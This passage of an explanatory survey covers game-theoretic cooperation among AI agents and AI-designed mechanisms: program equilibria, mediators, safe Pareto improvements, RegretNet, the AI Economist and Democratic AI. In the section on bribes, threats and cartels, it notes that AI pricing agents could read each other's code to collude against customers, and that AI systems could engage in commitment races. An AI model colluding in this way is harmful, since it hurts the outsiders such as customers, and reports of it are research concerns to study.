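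These programs cooperate only if their texts match exactly. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that if one player adds a comment to the code, the programs defect on each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. Independent developers would almost never write identical programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away. Both funds value a dollar spent on global warming at 2, whichever fund gives it, and a dollar spent on cleaning their own town's streets at 3. Each fund gets 40,000 units of value if both give to global warming and 30,000 if both clean streets. But each does better by cleaning its own streets, whatever the other does. If AI systems managed the funds, each would probably contain code about its own town, so the texts would differ.

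*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proofs instead of comparing the programs' texts. Its programs cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them, however different its code looks. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, such a program never cooperates with a defector. The outcome is less obvious when two of these programs meet. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail.

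A theorem that the logician Löb published in 1955 shows they succeed. Write *P* for the statement "both programs cooperate". Löb's theorem holds that if a proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Here it can prove that if-then statement from the code alone, because both programs will cooperate if a proof of *P* exists. So *P* is provable, the searches find the proof, and both programs cooperate. A real computer can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch extended the theorem to programs that only look for proofs up to a certain length. They still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

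*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this kind of reasoning in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs. It proves that if players can change what their programs do without the others noticing, only the original game's equilibrium outcomes remain (leaving aside equilibria that involve chance). Publishing code therefore doesn't help if its owner can secretly run something else.

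*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simpler program that needs no logic. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. When two such programs meet, the simulated one may start a simulation of its own, and so on. Each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain has about 100 levels on average. The last level cooperates, and every level above copies it. A program that always defects gets an average payoff of only 1.02 against this one, which cooperates with it 1% of the time. Its owner would do better to choose a program that cooperates, which would get 2.

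Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Each level of simulation takes the place of a round. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the method runs into difficulty with three players, because each program then has two others to simulate. If each program has a 1% chance of not simulating, every simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, and their number grows exponentially.

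These results all describe what people could achieve by submitting programs. They don't show that an AI system would discover such a program itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that when researchers have applied standard learning algorithms to program games, the algorithms have learned to defect.

### One proof for four mechanisms

People can rarely read each other's decision procedures, but they do use repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers all four mechanisms with one theorem. If a game has a Nash equilibrium that every player likes less than some other combination of actions, then under each mechanism the players can get the payoffs of that better combination in equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that it involves no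 empty threats, because following the plan remains best for each player at every point, even after someone has broken it.

The proof relies on permanent punishment. Everyone takes the better actions until somebody deviates, and then everyone plays the bad equilibrium forever. The threat is credible because when everyone else is defecting, a player can do no better than defect too.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so the threat works when the chance *d* of another round is at least 1/2. A stronger temptation raises the threshold. In a trust game that Tewolde and colleagues use, one player can take 20 instead of 10, but gets only 4 a round after trust is lost. That player gains 10 once and loses 6 in every later round, so the threat works only when *d* is at least 5/8.

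Players with short memories can still cooperate. If they can look back only three rounds and *d* is 0.8, a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 but loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. But for players with limited memory, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

Under reputation, partners change every round, so players have to keep track of who deserves punishment. In the proof, everyone starts "good". A player turns "bad" by failing to cooperate when everyone in the match was good, but not by defecting on a bad partner. To apply this rule, players need to know whom their partner faced in the past and how those people had behaved, because a list of the partner's own actions wouldn't show whether the partner defected to punish a cheat or was cheating.

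A mediator is a third party that players can choose to delegate their decision to, and that follows a rule published in advance. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone.

| | Column: Delegate | Column: Cooperate | Column: Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
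| **Row: Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row gets at least as much by delegating as by defecting, and gets more if Column delegates too. The mediator has to be able to act for the players, because if it could only recommend cooperation, each player would gain by ignoring the advice.

Punishing everyone because one player stayed out may work badly in practice. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021) compared a punishing mediator with a milder "Pareto mediator", which tries to make the players who delegate better off without making any of them worse off. In simulations, learning agents did not all delegate to the punishing mediator, and total welfare was higher under the Pareto mediator. They also proved that in two-player games, under mild conditions, players will always delegate to the Pareto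 mediator. With more players, staying out is sometimes better.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players sign one that lets anyone who cooperates collect 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. If Row alone defects, Row gets 3 − 2 = 1 and Column gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, each gets 1. Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the better choice, as long as someone enforces the contract.

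The theorem does not require the players to be software. AI may make the mechanisms easier to use, since programs can keep complete records and pay one another automatically. But the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and the four mechanisms differed widely in effectiveness in tests with language models. Conitzer and Oesterheld also doubt how far repetition can be relied on to sustain cooperation, since a nuclear war, for example, would happen only once. In one model they cite, players hear about defections through a social network, and a gradual change in conditions can suddenly shift the whole group from full cooperation to none.

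### Disclosing secrets on conditions

The players in these examples know one another's payoffs. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that when a buyer and seller don't know each other's values, no rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Programs might avoid this problem by making disclosure conditional. Suppose an object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.5 to the buyer. If the seller simply revealed the 0.3, the buyer could offer 0.31. Instead, each trader submits a program that reveals its owner's value only if the other program is bound to do the same, and to trade at the midpoint between the two values whenever the buyer's is higher. The programs then reveal both values and trade at 0.4, so each trader gains 0.1.

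If either trader submits a different program, the other trader's program discloses nothing and refuses to trade, so neither trader gains by switching. The same two programs would carry out every worthwhile trade, and nobody would have to pay a subsidy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that nobody can check whether traders misstate their values, whereas conditional disclosure assumes that the programs can. The programs might check by reading an AI agent's instructions, but an owner who expected this could write a false limit into those instructions. The method therefore works only for facts that owners can't fake, such as audited costs.

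Some traders would also rather keep their values private. If each trader's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a seller with a value of 0 expects to gain 0.25 from disclosing it and trading at the midpoint of the two values. In the equilibrium where each trader names a price and they split the difference, the same seller expects to gain about 0.28. This seller would disclose only because the buyer's program rejects every other kind of deal.

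Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, builds on Fearon's work and considers private information and the lack of credible commitments the most plausible reasons for rational states to fight. One example is two states that dispute a territory neither can divide. If the territory is worth 10 to each, the stronger state would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 2, then war is worth 4 to the stronger state and 2 to the weaker. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 6 and 4. A war simulator that both sides trusted could supply the odds. But each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate. Each may also be unable to commit to accepting the lottery's result.

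### Too many equilibria

None of these mechanisms removes the bad equilibrium in which everyone defects. In the mediator's table, if Column defects, Row gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In the program game, a player who faces a program that always defects can't do better than submit the same program. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that everyone turning down the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium in the social dilemmas they study.

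Both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but program equilibria can support many other outcomes too. Suppose Row always cooperates, while Column cooperates 60% of the time. Row averages 1.2 and Column 2.4. Both get more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so programs that punish any departure can hold them to this arrangement. Column will prefer it and Row will prefer equal shares, and the theorem doesn't specify how to choose between them.

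Conitzer and Oesterheld think equilibrium selection affects every approach they discuss. If each designer builds an agent for an equilibrium that slightly favours its owner, the agents' strategies may not fit together, and the result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. Economists predicting behaviour can just list all the equilibria, but people who build AI agents have to get those agents to settle on the same one.

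### Bribes, threats and cartels

A contract works because it takes effect only when both players have accepted it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments won't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player commits to them independently. The reason is easiest to see when the temptation to defect is strong, so suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 3. Row can promise to pay Column 1.1 if Column cooperates while Row defects. Column then cooperates, because it gets 1.1 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. Row keeps 2.9, which is more than the 2 it would get if both cooperated. Row would therefore rather pay Column to cooperate than cooperate itself, and the same is true of Column. With the original payoff of 3, the payment would leave Row with just under 2 and wouldn't be worth offering.

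Software that makes promises credible makes threats credible too. In the game of chicken, each driver has a reason to be the first to throw out the steering wheel, and Clifton worries about similar commitment races between AI systems, or between the people who run them. He thinks transparency could help or hurt. A state that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if nobody can see it happen, so transparency could also encourage these commitments.

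The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies conflict between powerful AI systems. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example of how a race between two such systems could end badly. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns about the other's. They could promise to back down if their demands clash, but a rival that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more. Each may therefore prefer to make its demand unconditional.

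Conditional commitments can also help a group at the expense of outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices can make the monopoly price each seller's best choice. Price cuts no longer win customers, because the other sellers automatically match them. AI agents that could read one another's pricing code might be able to collude this way without a written promise.

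### Improvements that leave the dispute alone

Parties that can't agree on who should get what may still be able to agree to make their dispute less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain well. Each commission can send the army to demand the desert or use it only to defend its own territory. If both demand the desert, they fight a war in which each country loses 3. The countries could also send only their leaders, without armies, but neither would normally risk this because an armed rival would invade.

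Suppose each parliament orders its commission to leave the army at home if the other parliament does the same. Both parliaments also promise to pay their commissions as if a clash between the two leaders were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should bargain in the same way, but the countries get different results because a clash between the leaders harms them less than a war would.

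| What the commissions do | Result with armies | Result without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row, and both do much better in one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves everyone at least as well off however the commissions play. The parliaments can accept it without knowing how likely war was or agreeing on who deserves the desert. In one equilibrium of the original game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and war breaks out one time in sixteen. If the commissions played that way, each country would average 0.75 with armies and 1 without them. Programs that read one another's code could enforce the condition that both sides give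 the new orders.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and scale. The second assumption might fail for human negotiators, who would know that nobody will die if talks break down, whatever their contracts say. It seems more plausible for AI agents whose designers can set what they value. A related proposal is to give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra concern that blackmailers can threaten instead of the things its owner cares about. If the agent gives in to those threats just as readily, a blackmailer loses nothing by switching to them, and a threat that is carried out does less harm.

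*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes another way to do this, in which players pay one another rather than paying negotiators to care about a harmless clash. In the paper's version of chicken, the second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. Normally the second driver would never choose this. The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and commit to let the two slips determine what they do and who pays whom.

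| On paper | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the drivers face the same strategic choice on paper as they did on the road. The second driver concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8, which gives the payoffs of 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they must still crash 5 times in 12 and otherwise swerve, for an average payoff of −2 each. If the agreement ruled out crashes altogether, daring would be less risky and the drivers might do it more often. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements available in more games than earlier methods had, and made the improvements larger.

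Parties may still disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, since one can favour Aliceland and another Bobbesia. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study programs that keep their original demands but renegotiate if those demands would lead to a wasteful outcome (*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, 2024). The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that under certain assumptions, each party would choose to use such a program, and none would end up worse off than if it had fully given in to the others' demands. The group hopes to relax those assumptions.

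The group also worries that safe Pareto improvements could create moral hazard. A party that expects one to make any conflict less harmful may demand more from the start, so the other side may agree to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. Researchers have not settled how to check whether it does. AI systems may not work this out unaided either, since the models the group tried were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material.

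## Rules learned in simulated economies

When economists have no theorem that identifies the best rules, a planner can use a computer to search for good ones. The computer tries many rules, works out or simulates how self-interested parties would respond to each, and keeps the ones that score best on the planner's measure.

### Searching for a mechanism by computer

*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proposed treating mechanism design as an optimisation problem. The planner lists the possible outcomes, the preferences each person might have, and how likely those preferences are. The computer then searches through tables that assign an outcome to every combination of reported preferences. It looks for the table with the highest expected welfare among those that give nobody a reason to lie.

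Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between a walk, a film and a concert, with payoffs from one of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples. Everyone knows what Ben wants. Ann is equally likely to be in either of two moods, and only she knows which.

| | Walk | Film | Concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann in an ordinary mood** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ann longing for a walk** | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ideally, they would walk when Ann longs for a walk and go to the concert otherwise, for an average total of 6. But Ann would then always claim to long for a walk, because even in her ordinary mood a walk is worth 1 to her and the concert is worth 0. The best truthful table without chance picks the film when she is in her ordinary mood, which lowers the average total to 5. Tossing a coin between the film and the concert in that mood raises it to 5.5. Ann then expects 1 in her ordinary mood, the same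 as she would get by lying, so she has no reason to lie.

Randomness also makes the search easier. The unknowns become probabilities and the honesty conditions become simple inequalities, so a computer can use linear programming, a fast standard method. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that without randomness the problem is NP-complete even for two people, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. The table also has to work only for the preferences that the planner thinks possible, so results like Gibbard's, which assume that voters may hold any ranking, sometimes don't apply.

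The problem is the size of the table. Suppose two bidders compete for three items, and each item can have one of five values to each bidder. Each bidder has 5³ = 125 possible sets of values, which makes 15,625 pairs. For each pair, the table needs six chances of winning and two payments. That makes 125,000 numbers in all, which must satisfy about four million conditions. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng et al., 2017) reports that solving this took 69 hours. A third bidder would make the table nearly 190 times as large.

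### RegretNet

Dütting and colleagues replaced the table with two neural networks, which they call RegretNet. One network takes in all the bids and gives each bidder's chance of winning each item. The other sets each bidder's payment as a fraction of the value they stated for their expected winnings. The fraction can't exceed one, so honest bidders never expect to pay more than their winnings are worth to them. Training adjusts both networks to raise the seller's revenue over 640,000 randomly drawn sets of values.

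With no other goal, the networks would charge everyone full value, and real bidders would respond by bidding less. The training therefore penalises regret, which is how much more a bidder could have gained by lying. For bidder *i*,

regretᵢ = average of [ max *u*ᵢ(*v*′ᵢ, *v*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ, *v*₋ᵢ) ],

where *v*ᵢ is the bidder's true values, *v*′ᵢ is any false report, *v*₋ᵢ is what the others report, and *u*ᵢ is the bidder's gain, judged by the true values. Take the painting worth 10 to Ann and 7 to Ben. If the winner pays their own bid and both bid honestly, Ann gains nothing, but a bid just above 7 would have gained her almost 3, so her regret is 3. In Vickrey's auction it is 0. An auction is incentive compatible when every bidder's regret is zero, and training pushes towards this by minimising

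−revenue + Σ *λ*ᵢ · regretᵢ + (*ρ*/2) · (Σ regretᵢ)².

The weights *λ*ᵢ and *ρ* set the size of the penalty. At intervals the program raises each *λ*ᵢ by *ρ* times the remaining regret, so the penalty grows the longer regret persists. To estimate regret, the program starts from a false report for each bidder and improves it in 25 small steps.

The researchers tried RegretNet on five problems with one bidder and two items, for which economists had already proved the optimal auction. Its revenue came within about 1% of the optimum each time. In one case it earned 0.554, while a truthful auction can earn at most 0.550, so its auction was not quite truthful. On three problems with two bidders and two items, where the optimum is unknown, it earned between 1.4% and 3.8% more than the best auctions from earlier computer searches. Dütting and colleagues think the remaining regret, below 0.001, is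 too small to explain these gains, since it added only about 0.7% to revenue in the case they could check. RegretNet took about nine hours on the three-item problem that had previously taken 69 hours, and less than 13 hours on a problem with five bidders and ten items.

It is still only approximately truthful. Regret is an average over sampled bidders, so someone with unusual values might gain much more by lying. The search for profitable lies can also miss the best one. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) describes stricter checks for auctions of a single item. Such an auction can be made truthful if a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser, because the winner can then pay the lowest bid that would still have won. An exact solver searches the network for violations of this condition, and the researchers use any it finds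 for further training. In a set of ten auctions, the check took between 21 and 100 minutes.

### Mechanisms that language models write

Because even a truthful neural network is hard to interpret, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, had language models write mechanisms as short Python programs. Each round, the model is given some of the earlier programs and writes a new one, which a simulation scores on thousands of random bids. Before scoring, a hand-written step repairs any program that would reward lying. In an auction, this step raises the winner's price until every higher bid would also win. If the winner's bid is below that price, the item goes unsold. A flawed program therefore loses revenue, but it is truthful once repaired.

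The researchers first tested whether this process could rediscover Roger Myerson's 1981 formula for the most profitable auction of one item. The formula converts each bidder's value *v* into a "virtual value",

*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*),

where *F*(*v*) is the probability of a value below *v* and *f*(*v*) is the density of values at *v*. The highest virtual value wins, and the seller keeps the item if all are negative. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula becomes 2*v* − 1, so the seller should refuse any bid below 1/2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, began with a program that always returned 0 and reached the formula after about 200 rounds. Stronger models wrote it in one or two rounds and cited Myerson, so they were probably remembering it, which says little about how they would do on unsolved problems.

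A harder test concerned the money that Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments take out of a group, such as the 5 that Ann paid for the playground. The group can return some of it if each person's refund depends only on what the others report. With four bidders, two identical items and values between 0 and 1, the payments average 0.8 in total. The best-known rule designed by hand refunds each bidder half of the lowest bid among the other three.

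| Refund rule | Average total refund | Share of payments returned |
|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 0.494 | 62% |
| Written by a language model | 0.584 | 73% |
| Written by a language model to imitate RegretNet | 0.592 | 74% |
| RegretNet | 0.625 | 78% |

The readable programs performed somewhat worse but still beat the human design. The model was DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, so current models could well close more of the gap.

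Other papers apply the method to rules that no simple formula covers. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) uses it to produce programs that decide where to put several public facilities based on the locations people report for themselves. Each program comes with a description in ordinary language. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) applies the method to hospital policy. Its programs can use only a fixed set of administrative levers, and a simulation scores how well they work when healthcare providers adapt to each policy in their own interest.

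### Training a planner and its citizens together

An auction takes one step, so a program can search directly for each bidder's most profitable false bid. In an economy where people work, trade and pay taxes for years, the best response to a new tax is much harder to find. Researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to train simulated citizens to pursue their own interests, while a planner learns to set rules that raise the group's welfare.

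This joint learning is unstable because each change in the rules changes which behaviour benefits the citizens, and their new behaviour then changes what the rules achieve. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that if both sides learn at a similar speed, the rules always suit the citizens' past behaviour. The usual remedy is to train in two loops. The citizens adapt to the current rules in a fast inner loop, and the planner revises the rules in a slow outer loop, based on how the citizens adapted.

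In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how the time between tax changes affects welfare. They simulated 100 workers, each played by a small language model with an invented biography and an earning power drawn from American census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work. The same language model, with different instructions, acted as the planner and set the tax rates. The economy reached 62% of the best attainable welfare when the planner could change rates every 8 steps, 85% when it could change them every 64, and 90% when it could change them every 128. Longer intervals brought no further gain, because workers needed only about 120 steps to adjust to a new tax.

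Going slowly isn't enough at the start of training, when citizens have no skills. If they work clumsily under high taxes, they may end up worse off than if they hadn't worked, and so learn to do nothing. The planner then has nothing to learn from. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, therefore phased in the disutility of labour first and then taxes. They also kept tax rates highly random at first, so that citizens learned to cope with many different rates before the planner began to optimise. Welfare still fell while taxes were being phased in, and started to rise only after about 30 million steps.

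### The AI Economist

Researchers, mostly at the software company Salesforce, built the AI Economist to design income taxes. Its main test was a grid world in which four or ten citizens gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses. Building a house earns a citizen 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. The skilled citizens learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell, without being programmed to take these roles. Each simulation covered ten tax years. The AI planner set a rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each year and divided the revenue equally among the citizens at the end.

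In one version, the planner's objective was equality times productivity. Productivity is the total income of all citizens. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, and runs from 0 if one citizen has everything to 1 if all have the same amount. An economy that produces 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.6 scores 600, the same as one that produces 1,200 coins with an equality of 0.5. The researchers chose this trade-off themselves.

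The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on an extra coin of income at income level *z* to

(1 − *G*)/(1 − *G* + *a* · *e*),

where *G* is the weight the planner gives to people who earn more than *z*, *a* describes the shape of the income distribution around *z*, and *e* is the elasticity of income, or how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. If *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

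In a simple economy where each citizen makes a single decision, the formula is optimal, and the AI Economist arrived at nearly the same taxes. In the grid world, it beat the formula by 12% with four citizens and 8.6% with ten. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to trade. When the tax rate on the best builder's income rose, that builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest gatherers earned less, even though they never paid that rate themselves. The formula assumes that one person's response to taxes doesn't affect anyone else. A standard estimate from the simulated data put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3, so the researchers used that value when they compared it with the AI Economist.

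The citizens also learned to lower their taxes by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This works when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 20% above that. A citizen who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 coins in tax, while one who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 70. Citizens did this under both the AI Economist's taxes and the Saez formula, but not under a copy of the American federal schedule, where rates rise with income.

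Zheng and colleagues report that the planner's tax schedule had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets either side, and they call it a blend of progressive and regressive. Tacchetti and colleagues call it regressive, with rates above 50% at every income and up to 80% on lower incomes, and doubt that voters would accept it. Both descriptions concern only the rates. The planner shared out the revenue equally, so the less skilled citizens still got back more than they paid.

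An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a larger gain over the Saez formula (16%) and included a test with people. Americans recruited online played in groups of four for real money, under each of four tax systems in random order. The AI's taxes scored about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and their only statistically significant advantage on this measure was over having no taxes. They beat all the alternatives on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. Tacchetti and colleagues call the results "somewhat equivocal".

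The experiment also left out the simulation's trading, because the researchers could not make an interface for it that people found usable. Without trading, the experiment lacked the interactions through which the AI's taxes had outdone the formula, so it could hardly show whether this advantage carries over to people. Players also earned so much less than the AI citizens that the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. Some players walled others off from wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the AI citizens had never learned to do.

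Language models can now act as the planner without long training. Karten and colleagues' planner achieved welfare similar to the Saez formula's just by using the results of earlier taxes in its prompt. *TaxAgent* (2025), another tax planner built on a language model, raised equality in its simulation without much loss of productivity.

### Shared resources and shared chores

Several studies from 2026 apply the same kind of search to social dilemmas. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates a network in which each player shares a pool of resources with its neighbours. Players who cooperate contribute to every pool they belong to, the pools grow, and a planner divides the proceeds. A player who becomes too poor can no longer contribute.

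Dividing each pool equally destroyed cooperation, because players who contributed nothing received as much as those who contributed. Dividing it in proportion to contributions kept about half of the players cooperating but made the rich richer, with a Gini index of about 0.65. A neural network planner trained by reinforcement learning brought cooperation close to 100%, with a Gini index of about 0.3. The researchers then turned the planner's behaviour into a simpler rule based on how many neighbours a player has. The rule protects players with few neighbours from poverty, rewards contributions from those with a moderate number, and moves resources away from those with the most. It did almost as well as the planner.

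These players switch strategies using a fixed formula based on payoffs, and they can't change their links. Real people might drop some links to qualify for protection, a loophole this simulation could not reveal.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses language models at both levels. One model writes a program that controls all the players in a game. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the instructions, feedback and tools that the first model receives, and keeps the changes that raise a chosen measure of welfare. In the game Cleanup, ten players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning lowers the cleaner's own reward but benefits the whole group.

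Before the agent's changes, programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro earned the group an average of 1.93 per step, and those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0.86. Afterwards both earned between 3.1 and 3.2. The agent told the model to share the cleaning fairly, usually by taking turns, in every run where the goal was the worst-off player's result, and in none where the goal was the group's total. With Gemini, taking turns lowered the total by only about 1%, while equality rose from 0.55 to 0.98. A rival method that could change only the instructions sometimes did very badly when the goal was the worst-off player's result. In one case all the players cleaned and nobody ate, so they were perfectly equal but all worse off than if they had done nothing.

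Gallego points out that a single program controls every player, so the results are solutions to a coordination problem rather than equilibria among self-interested players. A player free to choose would do better by skipping its turn at the river. The method could help the owner of a fleet of robots, but robots with separate owners would still need a way to enforce the rota.

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) changes the reward that players are trained on. Two players share a tree with 16 apples, which they can exhaust by eating too fast, and the researchers disrupt the supply. They score each run by how well consumption, the stock of apples, equality and freedom from hunger hold up compared with an undisturbed run. They combine the four scores with a harmonic mean, which a single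 low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57. A program then infers a reward that would have favoured the better runs, and the researchers train new players on it. Players trained on a mixture of this reward and their own consumption exhausted the tree less often. Only someone who builds the players can use this method, since a government can't retrain its citizens.

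### How far the results carry over

Simulations are good for finding loopholes. The tax trick works for anyone who can choose when to earn, so a government could learn from it even if the simulated citizens were unrealistic in every other way. Simulated bidders in repeated auctions have also learned to collude, and Tacchetti and colleagues report that they did so more often when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest. But a simulation that turns up no loopholes is only weak evidence that a rule is safe. People discovered within a few short games that they could wall each other off, which the AI citizens never did.

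Claiming that one rule is better than another requires a much more realistic simulation, because the best rule depends on the simulated world. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their training in the same world, the planner set similar taxes each time, but the taxes changed substantially when they changed which citizens could reach the wood. The search is reliable for a given economy, but describing the real economy correctly remains a problem.

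Language models may simulate citizens more realistically than reinforcement learning does, but this can't be assumed. In Karten and colleagues' study, census data determine what simulated workers can earn, while a language model generates their reactions to taxes. The resulting tax schedule would be useful outside the simulation only if those reactions matched real taxpayers' reactions.

Another approach is to train behavioural clones on records of people playing the game, use the clones to design rules, and then try those rules on new players. Because the clones learn from people who played under the old rules, Tacchetti and colleagues warn that they may predict behaviour badly under new ones, especially when a whole group shifts from one equilibrium to another. For example, a model trained on records from the first years of the telephone, when few people had anyone to call, would not have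 predicted how fast telephones spread once enough people owned one.

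## Allocation rules designed by AI and tested on people

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have tested this use of behavioural clones most thoroughly, in games that people play for real money. Their best-known project, Democratic AI, is about how a group should divide the wealth its members produce together. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to find a division that most players would vote for.

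### Dividing a common fund

The study used a version of the public goods game, a standard tool for studying free riding. In each round, four players each get some coins and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a planner divides it among the players.

Suppose each player has 10 coins and the planner always divides the fund equally. If all four contribute everything, the fund grows from 40 coins to 64 and each player gets 16. If one player contributes nothing, the fund grows from 30 to 48 and each player gets 12, so the free rider ends up with 22 and the others with 12. If nobody contributes, each player ends up with 10. A contributed coin returns only 0.4 coins to the player who gave it, so the game is a social dilemma in which each player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do.

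A planner can remove the dilemma by paying each player 1.6 times what that player put in. But the players in these experiments often started with unequal wealth. One always had 10 coins a round, while the other three had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each. Koster and colleagues compared three standard ways to divide the fund. The table shows what each method would pay if the other three players had 4 coins each.

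| Rule | Divides the fund | If all give everything | If all give 4 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 8.8 each | 6.4 each |
| Libertarian | By coins given | 16 to the rich player, 6.4 to each of the others | 6.4 each |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins that players give | 8.8 each | 3.0 to the rich player, 7.5 to each of the others |

The liberal egalitarian rule treats someone who gives 4 coins out of 4 as more generous than someone who gives 4 out of 10. But it gives the rich player little reason to contribute. If the others give everything, the rich player ends up with 8.8 coins by doing the same and 10 by giving nothing.

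In a first experiment with 756 participants, people behaved much as one would expect from these numbers. Contributions fell from round to round under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

### Training a planner to win votes

In the AI Economist, the designers chose the trade-off between equality and productivity. Koster and colleagues wanted the players to choose it, so they trained their planner only to win the players' votes.

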